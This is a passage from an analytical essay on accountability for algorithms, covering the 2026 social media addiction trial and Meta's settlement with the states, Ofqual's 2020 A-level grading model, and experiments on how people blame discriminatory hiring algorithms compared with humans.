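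Cotter thinks such disputes are unequal from the start. Platforms keep their algorithms secret and restrict access to user data, which makes them the authority on whether a user's suspicion is true. In her chapter on Instagram influencers, she discusses this imbalance under the heading "Black-Box Gaslighting". The four YouTube creators had spent years comparing their experiences with those of friends and colleagues and with press reports. Cotter counts this as real knowledge of the algorithm, although it isn't technical. To win, the creators had to persuade a court to believe that knowledge over the company's denial.

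She is right about the imbalance, but this kind of knowledge can also mislead. When a creator's audience halves, the algorithm may have demoted her video, or the video may have been dull or posted during a cup final. She can't post the same video on the same evening under another name to find out which.

Researchers outside the company have similar trouble. Bose compared the likes and shares that two groups of posts on X, formerly Twitter, received in May 2026: one optimistic about AI and work, the other concerned about lost jobs. Among 392 posts found by keyword search, the groups did not differ significantly. But among 96 posts from 20 named accounts, the optimists, mostly executives, investors and AI researchers, averaged 3.1 times as much engagement, or 2.7 times after an adjustment for follower counts. The result depended on how Bose found the posts, and neither sample could separate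 the effect of X's ranking from readers' own tastes.

A randomised experiment can separate them, and a platform is best placed to run one. Bose cites a large one on Twitter, in which the personalised timeline gave right-leaning political content an advantage in six of seven countries.

Creators who cannot find out what a platform is doing often concentrate on what they can change themselves. Instagram influencers try to learn the rules of what Cotter calls "the visibility game", and one described influencers as "kneeling in worship of the algorithm". *How User Understandings of Algorithmic Governance Serve to Extend the Power* (Bruns, 2026) summarises Nadia Urban's study of 179 popular YouTube videos that explain YouTube's algorithm. The videos present the algorithm as a fact of life and make users responsible for their own success or failure. This resembles the market-law framing, except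 that it blames the creator. The videos Urban studied suggest that understanding algorithms may just make people better at obeying platforms, rather than better able to challenge them, as Cotter hopes.

### The feed as a product

Lawsuits can give outsiders information that creators and researchers lack. In early 2026, jurors in Los Angeles saw internal Meta documents in a case against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and later developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with how one looks.

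Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects American platforms from liability for what their users publish. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) explains how Kaley's lawyers avoided this obstacle by suing over the design of the apps. They argued that infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters made the apps a "digital casino". On this view, a social media app is a product like a car or a toaster, and its maker can be liable for harm caused by a defect, whoever wrote the posts.

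The claim only works if a court can separate design from content, which is difficult because an endless feed of boring posts would hook hardly anyone. Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes she had, and that she used beauty filters. The companies built both features. But she also kept comparing herself with other people, which depends partly on what those people chose to post.

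A post's ranking depends on both its content and how the company chooses to weight people's reactions to it. Kaley's lawyers emphasised features such as autoplay, so her case leaves open whether a company could be liable for ranking a rant above baby photos. Separating the content from the company's choices is less of a problem in lawsuits over chatbots, where the company's own system writes the words.

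Meta and Google argued that their apps had not caused Kaley's illness. They pointed out that her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and that her therapist had never documented social media as a factor. They also said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. Google's spokesman added that YouTube was a streaming platform and "not a social media site".

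Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. He asked why people would "keep using the product" if they weren't having a good experience, but Kaley's complaint was that she couldn't stop using it.

Research on whether social media harms young people is mixed. Scientific American reports that some studies find an addictive effect roughly comparable to that of gambling, while others find that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on wellbeing than those who don't use it. But the jury only had to decide whether the platforms were a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, which could be true even if the abuse mattered more.

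### The verdict and the settlements

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent "in the design or operation of their platforms" (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). It also found that they had failed to warn users of the dangers. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley on every question, according to Good Morning America.

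The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and Meta has to pay 70 percent. One of the documents the jurors had seen read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

Some of the jurors explained their verdict afterwards in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). One said they had followed the law as the court presented it. Another said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it." She seems to have blamed the companies as well as finding them liable.

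The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July. Kaley's trial was a test case for about 2,000 others, but the second trial in Los Angeles produced no verdict. Meta settled during jury selection, and then Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled too, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

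A separate case brought by state governments also ended in a settlement. The states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of hiding what it knew about the risks. Meta tried to use Section 230 to stop the trial, but a federal appeals court dismissed its appeal, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The trial began in Oakland in August.

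Around the sixth day of the trial, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court entered the agreement on 26 August, with no admission of liability. Meta has accepted new obligations but denies the allegations.

Several of these obligations concern features that Kaley's lawyers criticised. Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes on minors' posts and let young users choose a feed that is not personalised. Nine months earlier, Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) had challenged California's restrictions on personalised feeds.

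The default limits respond to the weakness of voluntary tools. The day before the settlement, lawyers for the states questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. They accused him of publicly promoting it even though very few teenagers used it. Some may have found it patronising, like the participant in the workshops, and others may never have seen it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a limit built into the product is fundamentally different from a tool that a teenager or parent has to find and turn on. It also interprets the settlement as recognition that Meta shares responsibility for the environment it creates.

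Meta must also pay for an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to talk to the states' attorneys general. This reduces Meta's secrecy and partly corrects the imbalance that Cotter describes, at least on children's safety. It may not help a Black creator who wants to know why her audience has shrunk.

Meta says the settlement will succeed only if TikTok, YouTube and other platforms adopt the same measures. If they do, Meta's payments will rise and the daily limit will fall to one hour. The company has a point, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open another app. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, said the payment was "hardly a body blow" to a company that made a profit of about $16 billion in its latest quarter.

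The settlement does not directly affect the thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families in some of these cases, welcomed the settlement as a watershed in holding Meta accountable to the public, but said that "accountability to the families harmed must remain our focus".

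## The 2020 A-level grades in England

In August 2020, the British government dropped an automated grading system four days after students saw its results, whereas lawyers needed years to win changes from Meta. The system had calculated grades for A-levels, the exams that students in England usually take at 18 to get into university.

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. It asked Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, to arrange for students to be graded without them, and told it to keep overall results as close as possible to those of earlier years.

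### How Ofqual calculated the grades

For every student in every subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought she would most likely have got in the exam and her rank among her classmates. The grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, according to the summary of Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students with strict teachers. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

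For most students, the model therefore ignored the teachers' grades. It used the school's results in the subject over the previous three years to work out how many students should get each grade, and the teachers' ranking to decide which students got them. Ofqual's full report gives the formula for the share of a class that should get a certain grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here *c* is the share of the school's past students who did that well. The other terms adjust for how this year's class compares with past classes on GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. Ofqual used national data on how GCSE results relate to A-level results to estimate what share of this year's class (*q*) and of the past classes (*p*) would reach the grade. When GCSE records were missing, it reduced the adjustment by multiplying it by the proportion of students who had them (*r*), using the lower of the past and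 present proportions.

Suppose that Nadia is the best student in a chemistry class of 20 at a school with poor results. Of the 60 students who took the subject there in the previous three years, 25 percent got a B or better, although the national pattern would have predicted 35 percent. It predicts 40 percent for Nadia's class, which did slightly better at GCSE. If all the GCSE records are available, P is 25 + (40 − 35), or 30 percent, which is six of the 20 students. The formula carries forward the school's ten-point shortfall against the national pattern.

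| Grade | Past students | Teacher's grades for Nadia's class | Model's grades for Nadia's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 21 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Nadia's teacher gave her an A* and ranked her first. Her GCSE results were excellent, but they count only towards the prediction for the class. In an illustrative Ofqual table, 36 percent of students in the top tenth at GCSE got an A*. Nadia therefore adds about a third of an A* to her class's total, which rounds down to zero. She gets an A, the best grade available, and five classmates further down the ranking also lose a grade. If her university asked for an A*, she has missed her offer.

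Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of students close to a boundary. In this example, the adjustment does not affect Nadia's class.

After a consultation, Ofqual decided that the model would not reflect trends in schools' improvement, because it saw a risk of unfairness. Students would therefore not have been helped by their school getting better every year. In the same consultation, 89 percent of respondents agreed with the model's aims.

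### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Past results are a poor guide to the grades of a class of three, because one unusual student can change a small group's results a lot. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in the 2020 class and the total number of past students, an average that is closer to the smaller number. Ofqual used the teachers' grades when this figure was below 5, only the model when it was above 15, and a mix of the two in between.

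A class of eight with 24 past students scores 12, so the teachers' grades get a weight of 30 percent. A class of three with nine past students scores 4.5, and Nadia would have kept her A* in that class.

Latin classes are often small, and 72 percent of the schools that entered students for Latin kept their teachers' grades outright, compared with 9 percent for maths. The share of Latin students with an A or better was almost 20 percentage points above Ofqual's statistical prediction, while the difference in maths was 0.4 points.

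Ofqual expected small classes to benefit. It could have kept the national totals down by lowering grades further in large classes, but it decided this would be unfair to their students. Nadia therefore didn't lose her A* to offset another student's A* in Latin, though she might have been competing with that student for a university place.

### From results day to the "mutant algorithm"

Students received their results on 13 August. Of about 718,000 A-level grades in England, 39 percent were lower than the teacher's grade, nearly all by one grade, and about 2 percent were higher. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 percent were within one grade of the teacher's grade, but a drop of one grade was enough for some students to miss a university offer.

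National results had improved, with 27.6 percent of grades at A or above, up 2.4 percentage points from 2019. But students compared their grades with what their teachers had expected. They also had reason to doubt the model's accuracy. Ofqual's own tests suggested that it got one grade in three wrong even in history, its most accurate subject, according to Freeguard's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

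Students protested in the streets, and on 17 August ministers reversed the policy they had at first refused to change. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The other three nations of the United Kingdom also adopted teachers' grades. In *CAGs rule OK*, Sherwood welcomed the change and wrote that the algorithm was "for the shredder". He expected nearly all students to get the grades they deserved, though he admitted that he had no robust numbers and that some teachers had deliberately submitted inflated grades.

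On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", as PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020) reports. Kevin Courtney, a teachers' union leader, called the remark "brazen". Others accused Johnson of "shamefully" trying to dodge blame, according to Woodcock's *Boris Johnson blames exams chaos on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020).

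A mutation is an accidental change, so the phrase suggests that the algorithm had stopped doing what its designers wanted. But Ofqual's report notes that grades rose most in subjects with many small classes and calls this a sign of the approach "operating as intended". The model limited Nadia's grade because Ofqual had chosen to rely on her school's past results.

### Who acts on whom in 18,239 tweets

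*The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) studied how people on Twitter assigned blame. The data were 18,239 British tweets in English, posted between 12 August, the day before the results, and 3 September. Each contained a phrase such as "Ofqual algorithm" or "A level algorithm".

The researchers first compared the tweets with 36 billion words of web text to find words that were unusually common in the tweets. Four of these words referred to possible culprits: the algorithm, Ofqual, the government and students. They then looked at which words tended to appear near each of the four, and read a selection of tweets closely to see who was acting on whom.

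Heaton and colleagues assume that grammar gives clues about blame. In "the algorithm downgraded Nadia", the algorithm is the actor. "Ofqual downgraded Nadia" makes the regulator the actor, and "Nadia was downgraded" leaves the actor out. "Ofqual's algorithm downgraded Nadia" is harder to classify, because the algorithm acts but belongs to Ofqual. Heaton and colleagues think such phrases make it less clear who is to blame. The phrases could also be read as the company-tool framing, with a public body in place of the company.

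Tweets about the algorithm mostly presented it as the actor. One popular tweet said it had "caused today's chaos", and others said it was ruining lives or had failed somebody's daughter. This is the independent-agent framing, though some of the same tweets also called the algorithm racist or said it favoured the wealthy, as in the means-of-control framing. The word "ignored" often appeared near Ofqual's name, in complaints that it had disregarded warnings and offers of expert help. Tweets about the government often used "must", for example to demand a U-turn. Tweets about students nearly always described what was done to them. Ofqual's officials blamed over-generous teachers.

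The blame shifted over the three weeks. Early tweets mostly treated the algorithm as the actor, while later ones more often named Ofqual, the government or individual politicians. People also called the algorithm education secretary Gavin Williamson's on the day of the reversal, and Johnson's on the day of his "mutant" remark. The most popular tweet that day blamed ministers both for setting the parameters and for failing to ask the right questions.

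People blamed the algorithm first, probably because many had only just learned that it existed. Over the following days they found out who had approved it and who had received warnings. But the study does not count the tweets that blamed each party, so the size of the shift is unknown.

The search terms also skewed the sample towards tweets that mentioned the algorithm. A tweet saying only that Williamson had ruined someone's summer would not be included. Bucher's search for tweets about Facebook has the same weakness. Repetition is another problem. The researchers say they removed duplicates, but "father" appears near "algorithm" 991 times, which they trace to a single widely shared tweet.

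The grammar of a tweet is also indirect evidence of whom its writer blames. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment gave an AI higher ratings for causing harm than for being to blame for it. A person who tweets that the algorithm ruined her life may likewise see it as the cause but hold the government responsible for using it.

### Tweets about the NHS COVID-19 app

The same group found that this way of speaking was also common in tweets about another government system, the NHS COVID-19 app, which sent people alerts to isolate if they had been near an infected person. In *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2024) analysed 118,316 tweets from September 2020 to July 2021. They judged that nearly 97 percent of the 14,245 phrases with "app" and a verb presented the app as what they call a social actor.

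About half of these phrases were about whether the app worked. In 21 percent, the app informed people, in 15 percent it gave them instructions, and in 9 percent it gave them permission. Only 5 percent presented it as causing disruption. Twitter users wrote that the app "thought" they were still at home, or joked that it had decided to stop tracing contacts.

The 97 percent figure exaggerates how much people saw the app as an agent. The researchers searched for "app" followed by a verb and for "by the app" after a verb, so they would have missed "I deleted the app", in which the user acts on the app. They also counted statements that the app "needs" a recent phone operating system, though people who say this don't mean that the app has a will of its own.

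Most of these phrases do not express blame either. Blame became more common in July 2021, when the app told about 600,000 people to isolate and the press wrote of a "pingdemic". Some users accused the app of crippling Britain, while others replied that the government had caused the staff shortages. But people presented the app as an actor throughout the eleven months, whereas in the A-level tweets they increasingly presented institutions as the actors. This is possibly because the app kept sending its users messages, while the exam algorithm produced its results once and politicians then argued over it for weeks. Heaton's group has since applied its method to tweets about ChatGPT.

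### Did the model favour the privileged?

Critics had predicted unequal results. Emails published by Schools Week (2021) include a warning that inequality would be "baked into the system" because the model would judge students by their schools' past results rather than individual merit. The results seemed to confirm this, since the share of A-level grades at A or above rose most at private schools.

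| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further-education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Freeguard attributes much of the private schools' advantage to their small classes, where students were more likely to keep the grades their teachers gave them. Ofqual replies in its report that changes in grades differ between types of school every year.

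The comparison also depends on how the gain is measured. Private schools started with far more top grades, so their increase was about 11 percent of their 2019 figure, close to the comprehensives' 10 percent. At grade C or above, comprehensives gained slightly more than private schools. The colleges did badly on all of these measures, probably because their classes are large and few of their students kept the teachers' grades.

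Ofqual ran two kinds of check for bias. In the first, before the 2020 results came out, it applied the model to 2019, when students had sat real exams, and compared the predictions with the actual grades. It looked for larger errors at schools with more students from particular groups, such as girls, white pupils, children on free school meals or students from deprived areas. The differences were very small. The largest, in GCSE history, favoured schools with more white pupils on free school meals.

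After calculating the 2020 grades, Ofqual checked whether students' backgrounds were related to their results in the same way as in 2018 and 2019. It found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Unlike the first check, this one included the teachers' rankings, but it excluded A-level maths, the most popular subject.

These checks are good evidence that the model did not make things much worse for whole groups of students. But they use earlier results as the standard, so the model would pass if poor students got fewer top grades than rich ones in 2019 and the gap was the same in 2020. Someone who thinks the exams were already unequal could accept all of Ofqual's figures and still object that the model preserved the inequality.

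The checks could also miss what happened to Nadia. Suppose she is poor and gets one grade lower than she would have earned because of how other people did at her school, while an equally poor student at a school with excellent past results gets one grade higher than he would have earned. The average for poor students is unchanged, so comparing groups would not reveal her loss.

The means-of-control framing is therefore partly right. The model tied students to their schools' records and gave small classes an advantage, which helped private schools. The evidence does not show that it widened the gap between rich and poor students in general. The resentment also extended beyond poor schools. In a survey of 583 students by Bhopal and Myers, cited by Heaton and colleagues, only 21 percent were happy with their results, and students from all types of school felt that the algorithm placed little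 value on them as individuals.

### Whether blaming the algorithm helped ministers

After the reversal, Freeguard wrote, "Algorithms aren't to blame – humans are." He thinks it is too easy to treat the algorithm as a shadowy, independent actor. People had chosen its rules and data, and the Royal Statistical Society and a parliamentary committee had warned the government about the problems.

Both ministers and Ofqual had made important choices. Ministers wanted results close to those of previous years, which ruled out accepting the teachers' grades unchanged. Ofqual decided to rely on schools' past results, to disregard improvement and to exempt small classes. The government's instructions did not specify this model, though a defender of Ofqual could say that it was carrying them out.

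Johnson's phrase mentioned none of these people. He first used it nine days after the reversal, too late to help ministers resist it. People on Twitter responded by blaming him and his government. The London Economic reported that Marie Rimmer, a Labour MP, asked how he could say it "as though he isn't the Prime Minister".

But the people who lost their jobs were officials. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned. Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the education department, had to leave because Johnson had concluded that it needed "fresh official leadership", as The Canary reported. Williamson stayed in office and said that Collier's departure was a matter for her and Ofqual's board. This looks like an attempt to shift responsibility to officials, which he could have made without anyone blaming a "mutant algorithm".

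The protesters' focus on the algorithm may even have helped them. Their demand to scrap it was simple, and ministers could meet it within days without first agreeing on who was at fault. The drawback was that the government could then leave that question unanswered.

Ofqual provided some accountability. It published a detailed explanation of the model, although it withheld the precise details until results day, and its chair, Roger Taylor, apologised before a parliamentary committee. Taylor also chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government on the responsible use of algorithms. Freeguard wants the government to say who decides how it uses algorithms and to provide a fair appeals process. In 2018 the government had rejected proposals for a public list of its most significant algorithms and for a right to an explanation of their decisions. With an explanation,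 Nadia would have known that she missed the A* because of her school's past results, but she would still have needed someone with the power to change the grade.

### Why the government gave up so quickly

Most campaigns against an algorithm take much longer than the A-level campaign did. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns around the world, including this one, using timelines built from news reports, court papers and other public sources. In 24 cases, at least one organisation had stopped using the system because of its actual or potential harms.

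They divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover a system or its harms, investigate, spread the word and confront its owners. The owners then decide whether to repair or abandon it and, if they abandon it, deal with the aftermath. Critics of the A-level model went through most of these phases in a weekend. In Arkansas, disabled people whose hours of home care had been cut by an algorithm waited three years for a state court to rule against it.

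Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affect whether and how fast an owner gives up a system:

- whether the people affected use the system themselves or are merely subject to it
- what its owner hopes to gain from it
- how many other processes depend on it
- whether the public knows about it
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether regulators or legislators are willing to act

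Some of these factors should have helped the A-level model stay in use. Students could not opt out of its decisions, and universities were relying on the grades to fill their places. Johnson and colleagues found that systems of this kind usually last longer than consumer products such as chatbots.

Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations. An Uber driver whose account the company closes usually faces the problem alone, with no second opinion to show anyone. The press covered the protests heavily, and universities were about to allocate places, so ministers could not wait for the anger to pass. They also had replacement grades ready, because schools had submitted one for every student in June. By contrast, when courts in the United States ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to rush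 to find another way of assessing people.

This explanation fits the facts, but the study can't prove it. Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases, which probably excludes many systems that owners dropped quietly or that nobody noticed. They also relied on the reasons owners gave in public, and few owners gave any.

The A-level case is also unusual because exam boards replaced the students' grades en masse. Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm did not revisit the decisions it had already made. Johnson and colleagues, for example, found no sign that employers who gave up a hiring algorithm looked again at the applicants it had rejected.

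## Experiments on biased hiring

Amazon developed the best-known hiring algorithm that an employer has abandoned. The tool screened job applications, but it marked women down, for example when a CV contained the phrase "women's chess club captain". Amazon says it never used the tool. The news caused outrage in 2018, but a single scandal can't show whether people would have been angrier at a recruiter who had done the same thing.

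*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of this question. Most of them concern AeonTech, a fictional software company that hires almost no women although many apply. The cause is the first stage of selection, where each application gets one to five stars and only the best go on to a hiring committee. Some participants read that a human-resources specialist systematically gave women fewer stars, and others that a self-learning program called SigmaEvalu8 did.

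### The algorithmic outrage deficit

In the central study, 770 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination. The average was 73 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the program did. Bigman and his co-authors call this difference the algorithmic outrage deficit.

The effect size, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers), was 0.42. If you picked one reader of each story at random, the reader of the specialist's story would be more outraged about 62 percent of the time. The effect is therefore real but moderate, and most people who read about the program were still angry.

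This seems to be because people see less prejudice behind a program's decisions. In another study, 230 Americans rated whether the specialist or the program was sexist, disliked women and so on. The specialist scored 72 and the program 54 (*d* = 0.69). In the central study, the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these inferences about prejudice. That doesn't prove the inferences caused the outrage, since people who are already outraged may be quicker to call the culprit sexist. The program's score of 54 is also surprisingly high for software. Participants thought a program could be prejudiced, but was less likely to be than a person.

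The deficit appeared in five more experiments, on race, age and sex discrimination, with values of *d* from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best estimate of the size of the deficit among the public. In that sample the deficit was clear among men but only borderline among women.

In the central study, the first 240 participants did not show a significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants until a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely, but the researchers registered the extension publicly, and the final result is much too strong for the added recruitment to explain it.

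### Is the company blamed less?

Outrage at an act of discrimination differs from blame for the company where it happened. In three of the studies, participants answered questions about the company itself on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the company before they knew of any discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards | 64.5 | 60.2 |
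| Negative view of a company that hired few women | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Positive view of a company that hired many women | 41.9 | 50.8 |
| Liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The first two rows come from 458 Americans who rated AeonTech twice. Some disliked the idea of a program screening applicants even before they heard about any discrimination. The news then raised outrage by 41 points if the company used a program and by 49 if it used a specialist. Bigman and colleagues emphasise the smaller increase for the program, which fits their theory. But the final level of outrage matters more for AeonTech's reputation, and it did not differ significantly between the program and the specialist.

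The next two rows come from a study in which 211 Americans each compared a company that used an algorithm with one that used a specialist. Half read that both companies hired unusually few women, and they judged the company with the algorithm a little less negatively. The other half read that both hired unusually many women, and they gave the company with the algorithm less credit. These differences accounted for about 3 and 9 percent, respectively, of the variation in the ratings that other factors did not explain. The study describes the second pair of companies as leaders in gender equality, but the algorithm and the specialist both scored women above men, which some participants may also have thought unfair. People might react differently to software that treated everyone alike.

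The largest effect (*d* = 0.61) was on legal liability. In this study, 225 men from the United States and Canada read that women rejected for programming jobs were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The men were less willing to find the company liable if a program had rated the women. This result is largely to be expected, because such a claim requires intent and people see less prejudice in a program. The study did not test the other types of claim under Title VII. Jurors in a real trial would also hear evidence about how the company chose and checked its program, much as the jury in Kaley's case saw Meta's internal documents.

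There is therefore strong evidence that people are less outraged when a program discriminates than when a person does, but mixed evidence that they blame the company less. A study in Norway also measured what people wanted the company to do. In it, 155 technology workers at five firms that serve banks imagined that discrimination had occurred at their own company. One group read that a program called COMPNET had controlled the hiring of programmers for two years and penalised any CV with the word "women's". The other group read the same about a Mr Davie. Outrage was 6.2 out of 7 for the program and 6.6 for Mr Davie (*d* = 0.34), but the groups did not differ significantly in how far they wanted the company to apologise publicly, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. A sample of this size could miss a small difference, but these workers seem to have wanted the company to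 answer for the program's decisions as well as Mr Davie's.

The Norwegian study also tested whether the deficit comes from ignorance about AI. It was largest among workers who said they knew a lot about AI, and there was no sign of it among those who said they knew little, so more education about AI may not remove it. However, the workers rated their own knowledge, and this was the only one of the eight studies that the researchers did not preregister.

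### Sexist programmers

The people who develop a program may act out of self-interest or resentment, even though the program itself has neither. In another study, 783 Americans and Canadians read a version of the COMPNET story set at Amazon. Some of them also read that an outside firm, Beyond Computers, had developed the program. In one version, men had founded and ran the firm, 95 percent of its programmers were men, it paid women less, and it was known as a hostile place for women to work. In the other, women had founded and ran the firm, and it employed and paid both sexes equally.

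| Who or what rated the applicants | Inferred prejudice (1 to 7) | Outrage (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Davie | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Program from the sexist firm | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Program, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Program from the egalitarian firm | 3.79 | 4.96 |

All three programs treated women identically, but the one from the sexist firm caused as much outrage as Mr Davie, and the one from the egalitarian firm caused much less. Participants apparently looked for someone behind the program who had a motive, which is close to the company-tool framing. The deficit appeared when the story did not mention the program's makers.

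Participants rated their outrage at the program's behaviour, not at Amazon or Beyond Computers, so the study does not show which company they would have held responsible. They may also simply have disliked a firm that underpays women and carried this dislike over to everything it made, a possibility that Bigman and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore tried to make the program seem more capable of prejudice, without mentioning its makers. Of 737 Americans, half read that SigmaEvalu8 was like a human who forms tastes and opinions, and half read that it was a tool that performs calculations. Participants inferred more prejudice when the program was described as humanlike (60, versus 46 for the tool), but outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman and his co-authors suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more, which may have cancelled out the extra outrage. The result differs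 from the hotel experiment on prices, in which people reacted more negatively to a humanlike algorithm. It also suggests that a program with a personality does not provoke people the way sexist programmers do.

When a story leaves out a program's makers, people have no settled idea of why the program discriminates. In a short additional study, 183 participants considered three explanations: the program had learned to imitate earlier decisions, had learned its programmers' beliefs, or had learned to make independent decisions. They agreed with all three about equally. The second explanation resembles the company-tool framing and the third resembles the independent-agent framing, so the same short story can support either framing.

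More recent experiments make the company's role explicit. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) asked 113 British participants to judge an invented company, FloCos, that had to choose between two settings for its hiring AI. One setting was very good at finding qualified candidates but favoured men over equally skilled women. The other made more mistakes but gave equally skilled men and women the same chance.

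Participants who read that FloCos had chosen the biased setting felt more anger, contempt and disgust towards the company (*d* = 0.60) and were more willing to speak badly of it to others. Their condemnation was mild, averaging 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.7 for the fair setting. FloCos had a business reason for its choice, and nothing in the story suggests that its managers disliked women. People can therefore condemn a company for accepting a known bias even when they have no reason to think it sexist. No version had a human recruiter, so the experiment does not show whether an explicit choice removes the outrage deficit.

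### Dividing responsibility among four parties

In most of these studies, participants consider one culprit at a time, but in real cases people can choose among several. In 2020, the first distribution of Covid vaccines at Stanford's medical centre included only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians, but also some administrators and remote workers. The centre's leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also carried signs reading "We don't trust them".

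Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, begins with this episode and asks whether people who see a mind in an AI blame the humans less. None of her scenarios concerns hiring. In the first study, 180 participants each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. For each story, they divided the responsibility among four parties. On average, the programmer got 40 percent, the company 35, the government 17 and the AI 8.

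Participants also rated how far the AI could plan, make intentional decisions, feel emotions and so on. Those who credited it with more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. These are correlations, so seeing a mind in the AI may have led people to blame it, or people who wanted to blame the AI may have then described it as more capable. Few participants saw much of a mind in the AI. The average rating for emotions and personality was 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

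Joo then ran two experiments to test the direction of the influence. In the first, with 163 participants, some read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves Star Wars. Others read about an AI with no name or personality. Participants now rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7, instead of dividing a fixed total. They rated Tay more at fault than the nameless AI, at 3.0 compared with 2.4. The ratings of the programmer, company and government did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

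In the second experiment, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions. This story described what each party had done and added the company's AI management team as a fifth party. Participants again divided 100 percent among the parties.

| Party | Share with Tony | Share with an unnamed AI |
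|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| AI management team | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| Programmer | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Company | 23.2% | 29.5% |
| Government | 11.1% | 11.2% |

The AI's share rose and the company's fell. Joo calls this kind of shift moral scapegoating, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. She used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither change would have been statistically significant by the usual standard. She also had not predicted which human party would benefit.

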